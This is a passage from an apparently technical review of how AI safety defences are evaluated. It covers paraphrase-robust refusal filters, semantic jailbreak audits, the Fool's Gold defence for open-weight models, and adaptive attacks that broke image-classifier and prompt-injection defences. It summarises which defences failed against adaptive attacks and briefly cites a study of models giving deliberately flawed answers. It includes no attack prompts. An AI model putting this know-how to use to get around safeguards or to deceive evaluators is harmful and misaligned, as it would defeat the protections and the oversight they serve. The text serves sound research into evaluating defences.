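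Some paraphrases may have lost their harmful intent, so the filter was right to let those through. Maiorano checked 15 of the 300 by hand and argues that the result would stay significant unless about 70% had lost it. The counts do not support this. If half the paraphrases were harmless and the filter blocked none of those, it would have blocked 4 of 20 original jailbreaks against 5 of 50 harmful paraphrases (p ≈ 0.26), and 2 of 8 original prompt leaks against 0 of 20 (p ≈ 0.07).

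A criterion based only on whether the block rate changes under paraphrase will pass a defence that never blocks anything. The budget controls are an example. Maiorano describes them as resistant to rewording because their block rate did not fall. In an early run the rate was at least 98%, but only because the test sent requests fast enough to trip the rate limit. With slower requests, the controls blocked 0 of 60 originals and 0 of 300 paraphrases. They are meant to limit cost, and this test contained almost nothing they were designed to block.

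A fifth target put Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the full stack. The block counts were the same as for the filter alone, and Maiorano concludes that the model's safety training added nothing measurable. But the judge counted a response as blocked only if it contained the filter's fixed refusal phrase or one of two rejection codes. It would have missed any refusal in Gemini's own words, so the experiment cannot show whether the safety training helped.

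Maiorano concludes that a refusal filter's good score on a fixed set of attacks shows "wording-coverage, not behaviour-coverage". The data support that conclusion better than any particular figure for the loss.

### Six defences against fluent attacks

Several published defences rely on a property of one family of attacks. Token-level attacks often append a string of optimised, unnatural characters to a request. SmoothLLM makes random character changes to several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote over the responses. In its developers' tests, this reduced the success rate of one such attack to below 1%. Semantic attacks instead use fluent text, such as a role-play scenario, whose meaning a few altered letters do not change.

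Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, audited six defences that act on a model's input, using six open-weight models and 100 semantic attack prompts drawn from more than 40 public sources. For each defence, they stated the assumption it relies on and the pattern they expected in the data if semantic attacks violated that assumption. They report fixing these predictions before looking at the results.

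Five of the defences were tested on single prompts. Four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two, Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Method | Mean, six models | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.33% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Alters characters, then votes | 15.17% | 38% | 49% |
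| Erase-and-Check | Deletes the end of the prompt and checks the rest | 13.16% | 20% | 43% |
| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Masks words, has a model refill them, then votes | 10.66% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the prompt, then votes | 16.00% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity filter | Rejects improbable text | 11.53% | 11% | 52% |

None of the defences reduced the mean by more than 2.67 points. Semantic Smoothing, which rewrites prompts, is the closest counterpart to paraphrasing poisoned training data. Its rewrites preserve meaning, and the harm in these attacks comes from the meaning. With Semantic Smoothing, the attacks succeeded in 192 of 1,200 conversations (16%), compared with 80 of 600 (13%) without a defence. If conversations are treated as independent, the 95% intervals are about 14–18% and 11–16%, so the data show no benefit and do not establish that the defence made the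 attacks more successful.

Pratap and colleagues also stress that 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defence had a higher success rate than the undefended model, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter only decide whether to block a prompt, so they cannot make a model more compliant. Yet they account for five of the 11 increases, including rises from 0% to 11% for Erase-and-Check on DeepSeek-R1 and from 0% to 5% for the perplexity filter on Gemma 4. Something other than the defence must have differed between runs. The largest increase, 14 points for SmoothLLM on Phi-4, has a p-value of about 0.03 before any correction for the 30 comparisons.

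The results for Erase-and-Check matched the predictions. Its success rate was 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In 283 of 1,800 records, every shortened version still looked unsafe, and 91 of those 283 were successful attacks that the defence missed. Pratap and colleagues report this miss rate as 32.16%, with a 95% interval of 27.0% to 37.8%. But the 1,800 records are 600 conversations, each tested at three depths. With a third as many independent records, the interval would be roughly 24% to 42%.

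The sixth defence monitors a conversation as it unfolds, and the audit tested it on attacks spread over four turns. Attacks succeeded in 42.10% of 6,000 conversations. The monitor raised an alarm in only 12.1% of the successful attacks, compared with 15.1% of the failed ones. There is no undefended baseline to compare with the 42.10%, because the baseline runs used single prompts. The monitor was also published without a rule for combining evidence across turns, so Pratap and colleagues supplied their own, which may explain part of the failure.

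The audit did not run the token-level attacks that the defences were built for, so it did not confirm that its copies of the defences worked as intended. In the poisoned-data tests above, by contrast, the filters caught other poisoned datasets before they failed on the new one. The audit's judge was a guard model, Llama Guard 3. Pinneri and Louizos found that the verdicts of models in this family change under paraphrase, although three people checked a subset of the judge's labels in the audit. The prompts were static attacks, so an attacker who knew the defence could have done better.

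### Requiring every transform to pass

A claim that a defence works regardless of wording needs a rule that covers every registered transform. The rule in the Rewrite-First example required the residual attack rate to be at most half the undefended baseline in every combination. Such a rule limits the attack rate under each transform, not just the change between transforms. If unblocked requests are counted as successful attacks, Maiorano's refusal filter has an attack rate of 0.80 on jailbreaks in their original wording and 0.95 after paraphrase, against a baseline of 1, so it fails in both cases. The budget controls also fail, with a rate of 1.00 in both cases.

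A trial outside defence research shows how such a rule works. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) reports SPECFORM, a trial of whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Two models each turned the same statements into programs, once from connected prose and once from labelled instructions. The hypothesis was that labelled instructions would make the two models' programs behave more alike. Panossian tested this by changing one input at a time and, separately, two together.

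The transforms in SPECFORM were two ways of scoring the programs' responses, not rewordings. Linear scoring used the size of each response, and rank scoring used only the order of the sizes. Support required all 27 criteria to pass under both kinds of scoring in both tests. Of the resulting 108 evaluations, 89 failed.

| Test | Criteria passed, linear scoring | Criteria passed, rank scoring |
|---|---|---|
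| One input changed | 4 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Two inputs changed | 6 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The two-input test produced one notable effect, on a measure of how much closer the programs became. The effect was 0.517 under linear scoring (p = 0.0013) but 0.069 under rank scoring (p = 0.028), which is below the registered minimum of 0.15. A paper that used only linear scoring could have reported a large, significant effect.

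After unblinding the data, Panossian noticed a possible reason for the gap. Ranking compresses the ratio behind the measure, so a minimum of 0.15 may be harder to reach under rank scoring. This explanation may well be correct, but the verdict remained "not supported", and the problem became a design question for a future study. The registration had already fixed the sentence that the paper could print after a failure, and it described the secondary analyses as "a characterisation of a null, not a rescue of it". An outside timestamping service dated the plan before a public source of random numbers assigned the layouts, so readers can verify the order of events.

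The count of 89 overstates the number of separate refutations, since many criteria overlap. Requiring every criterion to pass is also harsh, but that made little difference in this trial. The other main measure was how well the programs could be matched to their source theory. Scores on it were between 0.469 and 0.523, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing and well below the required 0.80.

### Narrowing a claim and rescuing one

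A defence that works on one transform can still be worth having. Many attackers copy prompts from public websites, and a filter that stops those prompts takes few resources. Such a defence can also serve as one layer among several. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a layered defence whose first stage compares prompts with known jailbreaks. The researchers reworded 1,440 jailbreaks to get past that stage, and 232 (16.1%) did. Only 20 (1.4%) succeeded against the whole system, compared with 4.9% in their original wording. The researchers suggest that rewording may have weakened the attacks themselves. But they chose the rewordings to evade the first stage, so an attacker who targeted the whole system might do better.

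The usefulness of a narrow defence depends on who chooses the transform. If a share wₜ of attacks arrives in form t, where the residual attack rate is Rₜ, the overall rate is the sum of wₜRₜ. With Maiorano's figures, if 90% of jailbreaks arrive in their original wording and 10% as paraphrases, the share that gets through is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.815. This average can support a claim about ordinary traffic. But an attacker who can choose freely will always paraphrase, so a claim about security has to use the worst-case rate of 0.95.

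The sensible reply to the objection is to accept the defence and limit the claim to the transform tested. For example, the perplexity filter's developers had said that it fails on prompts written by people, because it looks for improbable text. In the audit, the filter's perplexity score flagged none of the 3,000 semantic attack records, which confirmed that limit without refuting any of their claims. Pratap and colleagues therefore call the result a failure of deployment rather than design.

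Researchers rescue a failed claim when they narrow it to fit the results. Suppose they register a claim that a defence works against jailbreaks in general, test it on original wordings and paraphrases, and find that it fails on paraphrases. If they then present it as a defence against known wordings and call the experiment a success, they have avoided the kill criterion. The narrower claim may be true, but they chose it because it fitted the data, so the same data cannot serve as an independent test of it. They should report that the general claim failed and, as in the Rewrite-First example, register the narrower one as a new claim.

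A good explanation for the failure does not change this. Panossian had a plausible argument for discounting rank scoring but did not use it to change the verdict. If researchers think before an experiment that a transform is unfair to their defence, they can leave it out of the registration and say so in the claim. Readers can then judge whether a defence with that gap is useful to them.

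## Effects confined to one model: Fool's Gold on eight open-weight models

A defence that works on one model can fail on another, just as it can fail when a prompt is paraphrased. This matters especially for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and alter. They cannot add a filter or a monitor later, so any protection has to be in the weights.

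### Two safeguards that failed on retesting

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested two such protections. RepNoise was supposed to stop a model from answering harmful requests even after an attacker had trained it further. TAR was supposed to remove weapons-related knowledge so thoroughly that further training could not restore it. Qi and colleagues chose these two partly because both sets of developers had said which attacks their protection should withstand and what would count as failure.

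Those definitions did not prevent overclaiming, because the original tests were too weak to reveal the failures. The TAR model scored about 25% on a four-option test of biosecurity knowledge, the same as guessing. Its developers had reported that two attacks left the score near that level and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the highest-scoring run of each exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. Repeating the attacks on RepNoise also exposed failures. At two of three training settings, the most harmful of five runs was almost as harmful as the undefended model.

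TAR's main result was an average over 28 attacks. Twenty of these were variations on training with one dataset, and only two used a method that had largely broken the defence in the developers' own tests. The average therefore gave the most damaging attacks a weight of 7%.

Each retest used a released version of a single base model. Such a test can refute a claim that the method secures that model, but it does not show how the method would do on others. Outside these retests, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that well-known attacks raised success rates on safeguarded models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

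### What Fool's Gold claims

The August preprint *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) describes a defence that assumes attackers will succeed in removing a model's refusals. After such an attack, the defence causes many of the model's answers to hazardous requests to contain an error in a critical detail, though they still read fluently. Before any attack, the model should refuse these requests as usual and answer ordinary questions normally.

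The main measure is the fatal-flaw rate, the share of answers with an error that would make the requested procedure fail without a layperson knowing why. GPT-4.1, a language model, judges each answer by checking three to seven critical details and scoring the weakest. If an answer without a fatal flaw counts as a successful attack, the residual attack rate is one minus the fatal-flaw rate. This definition of success is generous, since an answer can avoid a fatal flaw and still be incomplete.

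A controlled experiment on one model, Qwen3-14B, supports the basic mechanism. Russinovich trained copies of the model to produce a harmless marker phrase, half under a simulated attack and half in the normal state, with the same constraints on ordinary behaviour. In the copies trained under simulated attack, the probability of the marker rose from 0.55% before a real attack to 99.98% after it. In the other copies, it fell from 78.31% to 0.14%. Training can therefore tie a behaviour to the removal of refusals, although a marker phrase is much simpler than a wrong answer to a technical question.

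### Accepting the attack before looking at the defence

A defence can look strong because the attack on it was poorly done. In a conventional test, an attack that failed to remove refusals would count in the defence's favour. Russinovich prevented this by setting a fixed order for decisions.

Before defence training, every undefended model had to pass a feasibility screen. The screen checked that attackers could remove the model's refusals and that its answers then contained enough correct details. Without this step, the defence could have been credited with spoiling answers that were already worthless.

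After training, Russinovich derived a new attack on each defended model and tested whether the attack had worked before inspecting the fatal-flaw rate. An attack counted as working only if the model refused at most 20% of a reserved set of harmful requests, complied with the requests instead of evading them, and produced at most 25% degenerate outputs. Models that can answer with or without extended reasoning had to meet these conditions in both modes. If an attack failed, he gave the defence no credit and searched for a stronger attack. He reports eventually finding a working attack for every model he evaluated.

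These acceptance tests are validity checks that address the problem in the audit of semantic attacks described above, where four of six models refused everything even without a defence. They do not guarantee a worst-case attack. An attack could pass if it made the model comply, whether or not the answers were correct, and Russinovich could not choose among attacks by their effect on the fatal-flaw rate because he had not yet seen it.

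### The gates and the results

The defence had to meet four thresholds on each model:

- a fatal-flaw rate of at least 0.40 after the attack;
- a refusal rate of at least 0.85 on harmful requests before any attack;
- an increase of at most 0.10 in the judge's measure of how far the model denied help with harmless requests (the benign denial shift);
- a drop of at most two percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

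Russinovich registered these rules himself. He says he did so before taking the measurements they govern, and that he later made dated amendments.

The table gives fatal-flaw rates on validation prompts, which he kept out of training but used to choose the final version of each model. The last column shows what share of the answers without a fatal flaw the defence eliminated.

| Model | Undefended, after attack | Defended, after attack | Difference | Share eliminated |
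|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.136 | 0.202 | 0.066 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.508 | 0.378 | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.098 | 0.511 | 0.412 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.452 | 0.726 | 0.274 | 50% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.064 | 0.617 | 0.553 | 59% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.069 | 0.654 | 0.585 | 63% |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.018 | 0.857 | 0.839 | 85% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.186 | 0.899 | 0.713 | 88% |

Seven of the eight models passed. The exception, Qwen3.5-9B, met the three limits on ordinary behaviour but reached only half the required fatal-flaw rate. Its rate on separate test prompts was 0.225, so the failure was not specific to the validation set. The reported version had completed only the first of two training stages, and Russinovich does not explain why. Less training could also explain the failure, so the result cannot show that the defence fails on small models.

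Qwen3.8-27B is the best test of whether the recipe transfers. It came out after Russinovich had fixed the recipe and the test set, so he could not have tuned either to it. Its rate was 0.511 on the validation prompts and 0.523 on 100 fresh ones. But it is the successor to a family he had already used, and its result is almost identical to the earlier 27B model's. A new model from an unfamiliar developer would have been a harder test.

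The evidence that the models stayed within the limits on ordinary behaviour is weaker than the count of seven suggests. Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.8-27B each had a benign denial shift of 0.085, with 95% intervals that extend to about 0.11, so both passed only on the point estimate. Russinovich also used this limit to choose the final versions. A later version of the 122B model had a shift of 0.118, so he selected an earlier one. This is sensible engineering, but a model chosen because it meets a limit provides little independent evidence that the defence keeps models within that limit.

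No model lost more than one point on GSM8K, but gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B were tested on only 100 questions. At 90% accuracy, a score from 100 questions has a standard error of three points, which is larger than the drop the test was meant to detect.

### An undefended model that passes

The efficacy gate tests only the defended model, so a defence with a small effect can pass if the undefended model already makes many errors. This happened with gpt-oss-20b, whose fatal-flaw rate without the defence was 0.452, already enough to pass the gate of 0.40. On 100 prompts not used in training or selection, the defended rate was 0.632, only 0.135 higher than the undefended rate of about 0.50.

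The feasibility screen did not prevent this. It required the attacked, undefended model to give correct details at a rate above a registered minimum, which the paper does not state. gpt-oss-20b passed the screen with a fatal-flaw rate already above the gate. The gates' validity check on the attacked baseline did not exclude the model either. Russinovich acknowledges that the difference is more informative than the absolute rate for gpt-oss-20b. He reports both for every model, but the count of seven still depends on the absolute rate.

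An absolute threshold suits Russinovich's goal of making the attacked model untrustworthy, because an attacker who receives a wrong answer does not care whether the defence caused it. It also excludes a defence that only doubles the rate from 0.02 to 0.04, a large relative effect with no practical value. But an absolute threshold cannot show that the defence caused the wrong answers, so the gate needed a second condition based on each model's undefended rate.

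One option is the halving rule from the Rewrite-First example, which here requires a share of at least 50% in the last column of the table above. Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.8-27B fail this rule. gpt-oss-20b is exactly at 50% on the validation prompts but falls to about 27% on the untouched ones. The other four models pass clearly. If the rule instead required an increase of at least 0.25, only Qwen3.5-9B would fail on the validation prompts, and gpt-oss-20b would also fail on the untouched ones.

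Undefended rates can differ unpredictably between models. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) reports tests of more than 80 models. Rather than refuse or comply with harmful requests, many gave answers that sounded harmful but were deliberately flawed. This tendency varied widely within model families, and the researchers found no clear cause. A developer therefore cannot assume that a related model's undefended rate applies to their own.

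The absolute threshold also depends heavily on how strict the judge is. In a blinded audit, an expert confirmed 85.7% of the judge's fatal verdicts, but also found fatal flaws in 40.4% of the answers that the judge had passed. If p is the rate according to the judge and these proportions held everywhere, the expert's rate would be

0.857p + 0.404(1 − p).

Even when p is zero, this gives 0.404, so every undefended model would pass the 0.40 gate. The correction is rough. It comes from one expert and 101 answers with a definite verdict, the interval around 40.4% runs from 28% to 54%, and the judge's errors may differ between defended and undefended models. Still, a threshold that undefended models might pass under a stricter judge is a poor test of a defence.

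The same formula multiplies each difference by 0.857 − 0.404 = 0.453, which agrees with Russinovich's estimate that the gains would be about half as large. The gain of 0.135 for gpt-oss-20b would shrink to about 0.06. The expert's verdicts still give some evidence that the effect is real. In a paired comparison on Qwen3-14B, 22 of the 28 pairs with different verdicts favoured the defence, although the result was no longer significant when counting only the first answer the expert saw in each pair.

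On two other benchmarks, Russinovich compared fatal-flaw rates among answers that an automated grader had scored as at least moderately useful to an attacker. On the first, which had 50 prompts, the defence raised the rate by 27 points for Qwen3.5-9B, which had failed, and by 19 points for gpt-oss-20b, which had passed. On the second, which had 28 prompts, the rate rose by 15 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 23 points for gpt-oss-20b. The samples were small, but the results give no clear reason to count one model as a success and the other as a failure.

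### What attackers can recover by asking repeatedly

Russinovich tested whether an attacker could recover a fully usable procedure by asking the same question 64 times and combining the answers. He reported this measure but did not make it a condition for passing, so no result on it could have made a model fail.

| Model | Fully usable procedures recovered | Status of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
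| Qwen3-14B | 8.3% of 24 prompts | Valid |
| gemma-4-31B | 25% of 24 prompts | Valid |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.5% of 24 prompts | Valid, with a qualification about coverage |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 37.5% of 24 prompts | Exploratory |
| gpt-oss-20b, GLM-4.5-Air, Qwen3.8-27B | Not measurable | Failed the validity check |

The validity check required the method to recover enough correct procedures from the undefended model. Three otherwise passing models failed it. Qwen3.5-122B passed with the automated judge, but human reviewers put its undefended recovery rate at 29.2% and 37.5% on two sets of answers, below the required 50%. Russinovich therefore treated its result as exploratory, even though it would have counted as valid under the automated verdict.

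Fool's Gold claims in its abstract that wrong answers with nothing to mark them as wrong deprive the model of its value to an attacker. The results on Qwen3.5-27B contradict this. An attacker who accepted a combined answer only when the individual answers agreed strongly enough would have accepted 13 of 24, and all 13 were correct. The errors varied between individual answers, so the correct details won the vote. Qwen3-14B tended to repeat the same errors, which made voting less reliable. In a larger test on 74 prompts, the attacker would have accepted 15 combined answers, ten of which contained a critical error.

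Russinovich calls the Qwen3.5-27B result an important failure and limits the claim for that model to single answers. He also says in the abstract that the method is not a universal barrier to extraction. The results fit that narrower claim, but "seven of eight passed" does not mean that seven models resist a persistent attacker. A gate requiring a valid measurement and at most 25% recovery would have passed Qwen3-14B and gemma-4-31B, failed Qwen3.5-27B, and left the other four unresolved.

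### How many models a general claim needs

Russinovich concludes that an open-weight model can learn behaviour that appears mainly after someone removes its refusals. One successful model is enough to show that this is possible, so the failure on Qwen3.5-9B does not refute it. A fair kill criterion would have been failure on all eight models.

A claim that the defence works on open-weight models in general is more demanding, and the paper states no rule for how many models must pass. Under a rule requiring all eight to pass, the one failure would have been enough to reject the general claim. That rule is severe, since all eight would pass only 66% of the time even if each had an independent 95% chance of passing. A rule requiring six of eight would have let the claim stand. Either rule could be reasonable if fixed in advance.

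Eight models are also too few to estimate the overall pass rate precisely. If they were a random sample, seven passes out of eight would give a 95% interval of about 47% to almost 100%. To be 95% confident that at least 90% of models would pass, researchers would need 29 passes without a failure, since 0.9²⁹ is just below 0.05.

The eight models were not a random sample, and five of them belong to one developer's Qwen line. Russinovich counts five families among the eight, but only four developers. Related models often share training data and methods, so passes on five Qwen models would be weaker evidence than passes on five models from separate developers.

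Even so, one model cannot represent its family, as the Qwen results show, nor can one family represent the others. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine types of tampering. It found signs that the training which turns a base model into an assistant affects its resistance to tampering, but in opposite directions for Llama-3 and Qwen3, so a study of either family alone could have reached the wrong general conclusion. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 out of 1 while largely preserving the model's abilities. Five of the 21 models had added defences, but all five were versions of the same Llama-3 model, so the evidence about defences is much narrower than the total suggests.

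The range of attacks tested limits a claim in the same way. Most of Russinovich's tests with other kinds of attacker used Qwen3-14B, the model with the highest fatal-flaw rate. Five variants of the original attack left that rate between 0.91 and 0.96. One adaptive attack lowered it to 0.32, compared with at most 0.115 for an undefended model under the same attack. That attack left too many refusals to pass the acceptance tests. When the attacker could use another model's answers, the rate fell to 0.295, compared with 0.204 for the undefended model without that help. Both defended rates are below the 0.40 gate, but the gate did not apply to these attacks.

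Qi and colleagues recommend limiting claims to a defined attacker, and give the rating of safes as an example. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for Fool's Gold would specify the seven models and the type of attack, and would state only that about half or more of single answers contain a flaw the judge rates as fatal.

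## Published defences broken by stronger attacks

A low attack success rate can mean either that a defence works or that the attacks on it were weak. Other researchers have tested more than thirty published defences with adaptive attacks, and nearly all of them failed. The studies that broke these defences mention no kill criterion, so the failures were discovered only because someone else looked for them.

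### Image classifiers, 2018 to 2020

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a classifier get it wrong. Attackers usually search for one using the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They make a small change that should raise the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat. A typical defence paper claims that a classifier keeps a certain accuracy as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount.

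*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning they made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Some included a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others changed the input at random, so that one gradient calculation revealed little about the next. The rest chained so many calculations together that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. Attacks that allowed for these effects broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

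One of the six, thermometer encoding, rewrites each pixel value as a string of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and reported 80% accuracy under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 30% with a stronger attack. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the model easier to attack. A kill criterion that compared the full defence with adversarial training alone would have led the developers to reject their claim, but only if they had used a strong enough attack.

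The two defences that survived were both forms of adversarial training, and their accuracy under attack was only 47% and 15%. Athalye and colleagues say the claims for the second were weaker because its authors used a strong attack.

By 2020, adaptive attacks had become the standard way to test defences against adversarial examples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences whose authors had tried to attack them adaptively. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks must be tailored to each defence. A promise to run "an adaptive attack" is not a kill criterion, because authors can keep it by running a poor one.

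Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at one conference that fitted their description, so seven of nine is a fair estimate of how common the problem was in that group. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences to illustrate a range of strategies, so their thirteen successes do not show what share of all defences would have failed.

The problem remains unsolved for images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using standard techniques and publicly available models, then tested them on six commercial models that interpret images. The attacks succeeded 22% to 100% of the time in tests on misidentifying people and evading content filters.

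### Warning signs in an evaluation

Athalye and colleagues list five patterns in published results that suggest an attack is not working properly. In each, logic alone determines which attack should be stronger, so a reader can check for them without knowing how robust the model is.

| Pattern | Why it points to a faulty attack |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks succeed more often than repeated small steps | Repeated steps should do at least as well, so the search has probably got stuck |
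| Attacks without access to the model's internals beat attacks with full access | An attacker with full access can ignore the extra information |
| Attacks with no limit on changes fail on some images | With unlimited changes, an attacker could replace the whole image |
| Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient-based attack finds none | A search with a useful gradient should beat guessing |
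| A larger limit on changes does not raise the success rate | The larger limit permits everything that the smaller one did |

These patterns can serve as kill criteria for the evaluation rather than the defence. If one appears, researchers should withdraw the accuracy figure, although the defence may still be robust. The thermometer encoding paper reported results with such a pattern. Its full-access attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples made for a different model reduced it to 67%. A registered rule would have required the researchers to discard the 80% figure before publication, without extra work.

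The absence of these patterns is weaker evidence, since a poor attack can also behave consistently. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover every case.

They also recommend combining attacks input by input. Let s(a, x) be 1 if attack a succeeds on input x and 0 if it fails. The residual attack rate should then be

the average over x of [the maximum over a of s(a, x)],

and not the success rate of whichever single attack did best. Suppose that two attacks each succeed on a different half of the images. The best single attack scores 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

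### The binarization test

A more direct check is to plant a weakness in the defended model and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues describe one version, the binarization test, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). It turns the classifier into one with only two classes. Let ε be the largest change the claim allows. The test proceeds as follows.

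1. Remove the last layer of the defended classifier and keep everything before it, so that most of the defence stays in place.
2. Take one test image and make two sets of randomly altered copies. Inner copies differ from the original by clearly less than ε, and boundary copies differ by exactly ε.
3. Train a new last layer to separate the boundary copies from the original and the inner copies. If it cannot do so perfectly, skip the image.
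4. Run the original attack on the new classifier. Every boundary copy is an adversarial example, because it lies within the permitted distance and gets a different label from the original. A competent attack should therefore find one.
5. Give a random search about as many attempts as the attack had.
6. Repeat this for many images, and average the results for the attack and for the random search.

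The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images and does substantially better than random search. If random search succeeds most of the time, the test is easy, and passing it is little evidence that the attack is strong.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defences, some of which Tramèr and colleagues had broken. The test would have flagged eleven, including two that nobody had yet broken. Those two are the most convincing cases. In the first, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The researchers discovered that the evaluation code had let part of the model change during the attack. After they fixed that error and lengthened the search, the attack passed the test every time, and the model's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

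The second defence used a detector to reject suspicious images. For such defences, Zimmermann and colleagues run the test twice. The attack must find a planted example that escapes the detector in the first test and one that triggers it in the second, inverted test. An attack that ignores the detector should fail at least one of the two. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

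The two evaluations that the test missed show its limits. In one, the attack worked, but the authors had used it to push inputs away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot catch this because its two-class model makes no mistakes before the attack. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

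An attack can fail the test and still work, as four of the improved attacks broke their defences while scoring below 0.95. The study also can't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model, because all thirteen original evaluations had overstated robustness.

Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with a hard version of the test and easing it until the attack passes, then checking that random search still does much worse. They do not say how much worse, so authors could keep easing the test and call a small gap sufficient. To serve as a registered criterion, the test would need a fixed minimum gap. It would then do for image classifiers roughly what the attack acceptance tests did for Fool's Gold.

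### Twelve defences of language models

Researchers who moved to language models often went back to static attacks, testing defences on fixed collections of known jailbreaks or prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads for a user). Some also ran general-purpose automated attacks, usually with small budgets and without adapting them to the defence.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The table gives the highest success rate from the automated attacks.

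| Defence | Approach | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off trusted text in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 100% |
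| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Protect AI | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input stops a model from repeating a secret key | Above 80% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 95% |

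The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the attacker's task, which was about the same as with no defence. The other figures are attack success rates. On the benchmark's static attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%.

These percentages do not rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each original paper's test procedure and picked the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They also gave the attacker a lot of computing power and did not try to measure how much each break required. A rate of 95% therefore refutes a claim that a defence is secure, but it does not show how long the defence would delay a real attacker. The researchers checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled.

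The attacker's access also affected the results. The automated search against the detectors received each detector's confidence score, which a deployed product might not reveal. Against MELON, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence, and 95% with full knowledge of it.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the automated search broke 69% of them.

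A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded, so the comparison does not show that a typical participant did better than the search. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed more than 99% of the time. But the competition did reveal weaknesses that the automated search had missed, and a claim that a system is secure has to hold against the best attacker.

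Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a larger system, and their results do not refute that narrower claim.

### Static and adaptive rates in 2026

Later work confirms that static tests give lower attack success rates, but the gap varies between models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran static and adaptive attacks on seven of the same twelve defences and took the worst result for each. On one small open-weight model, the average success rate was 21.7% under static attacks and 41.8% under adaptive ones. On a second model the gap was 11.5 points, so the average gap was about 16 points.

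This is much smaller than the jump from 1% to 95%, and even these figures aren't directly comparable. The static rates come from 420 test cases, and the adaptive rates from 40 chosen because they were vulnerable. Static attacks might also have succeeded more often on those 40. Isolating the effect of adaptation would have required reporting both rates on the same cases.

The same paper proposes a defence called RETA, which trains a model to check whether each action follows from the user's request. Six adaptive attacks each succeeded against it less than 10% of the time, with average rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models. That would be 7 and 9 successes in 240 attempts, if there were 40 cases per attack. At that sample size, an attack that succeeded three times (7.5%) would have a 95% interval of about 2% to 20%. RETA has faced a harder test than most of the twelve earlier defences did,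 although its own developers ran the test.

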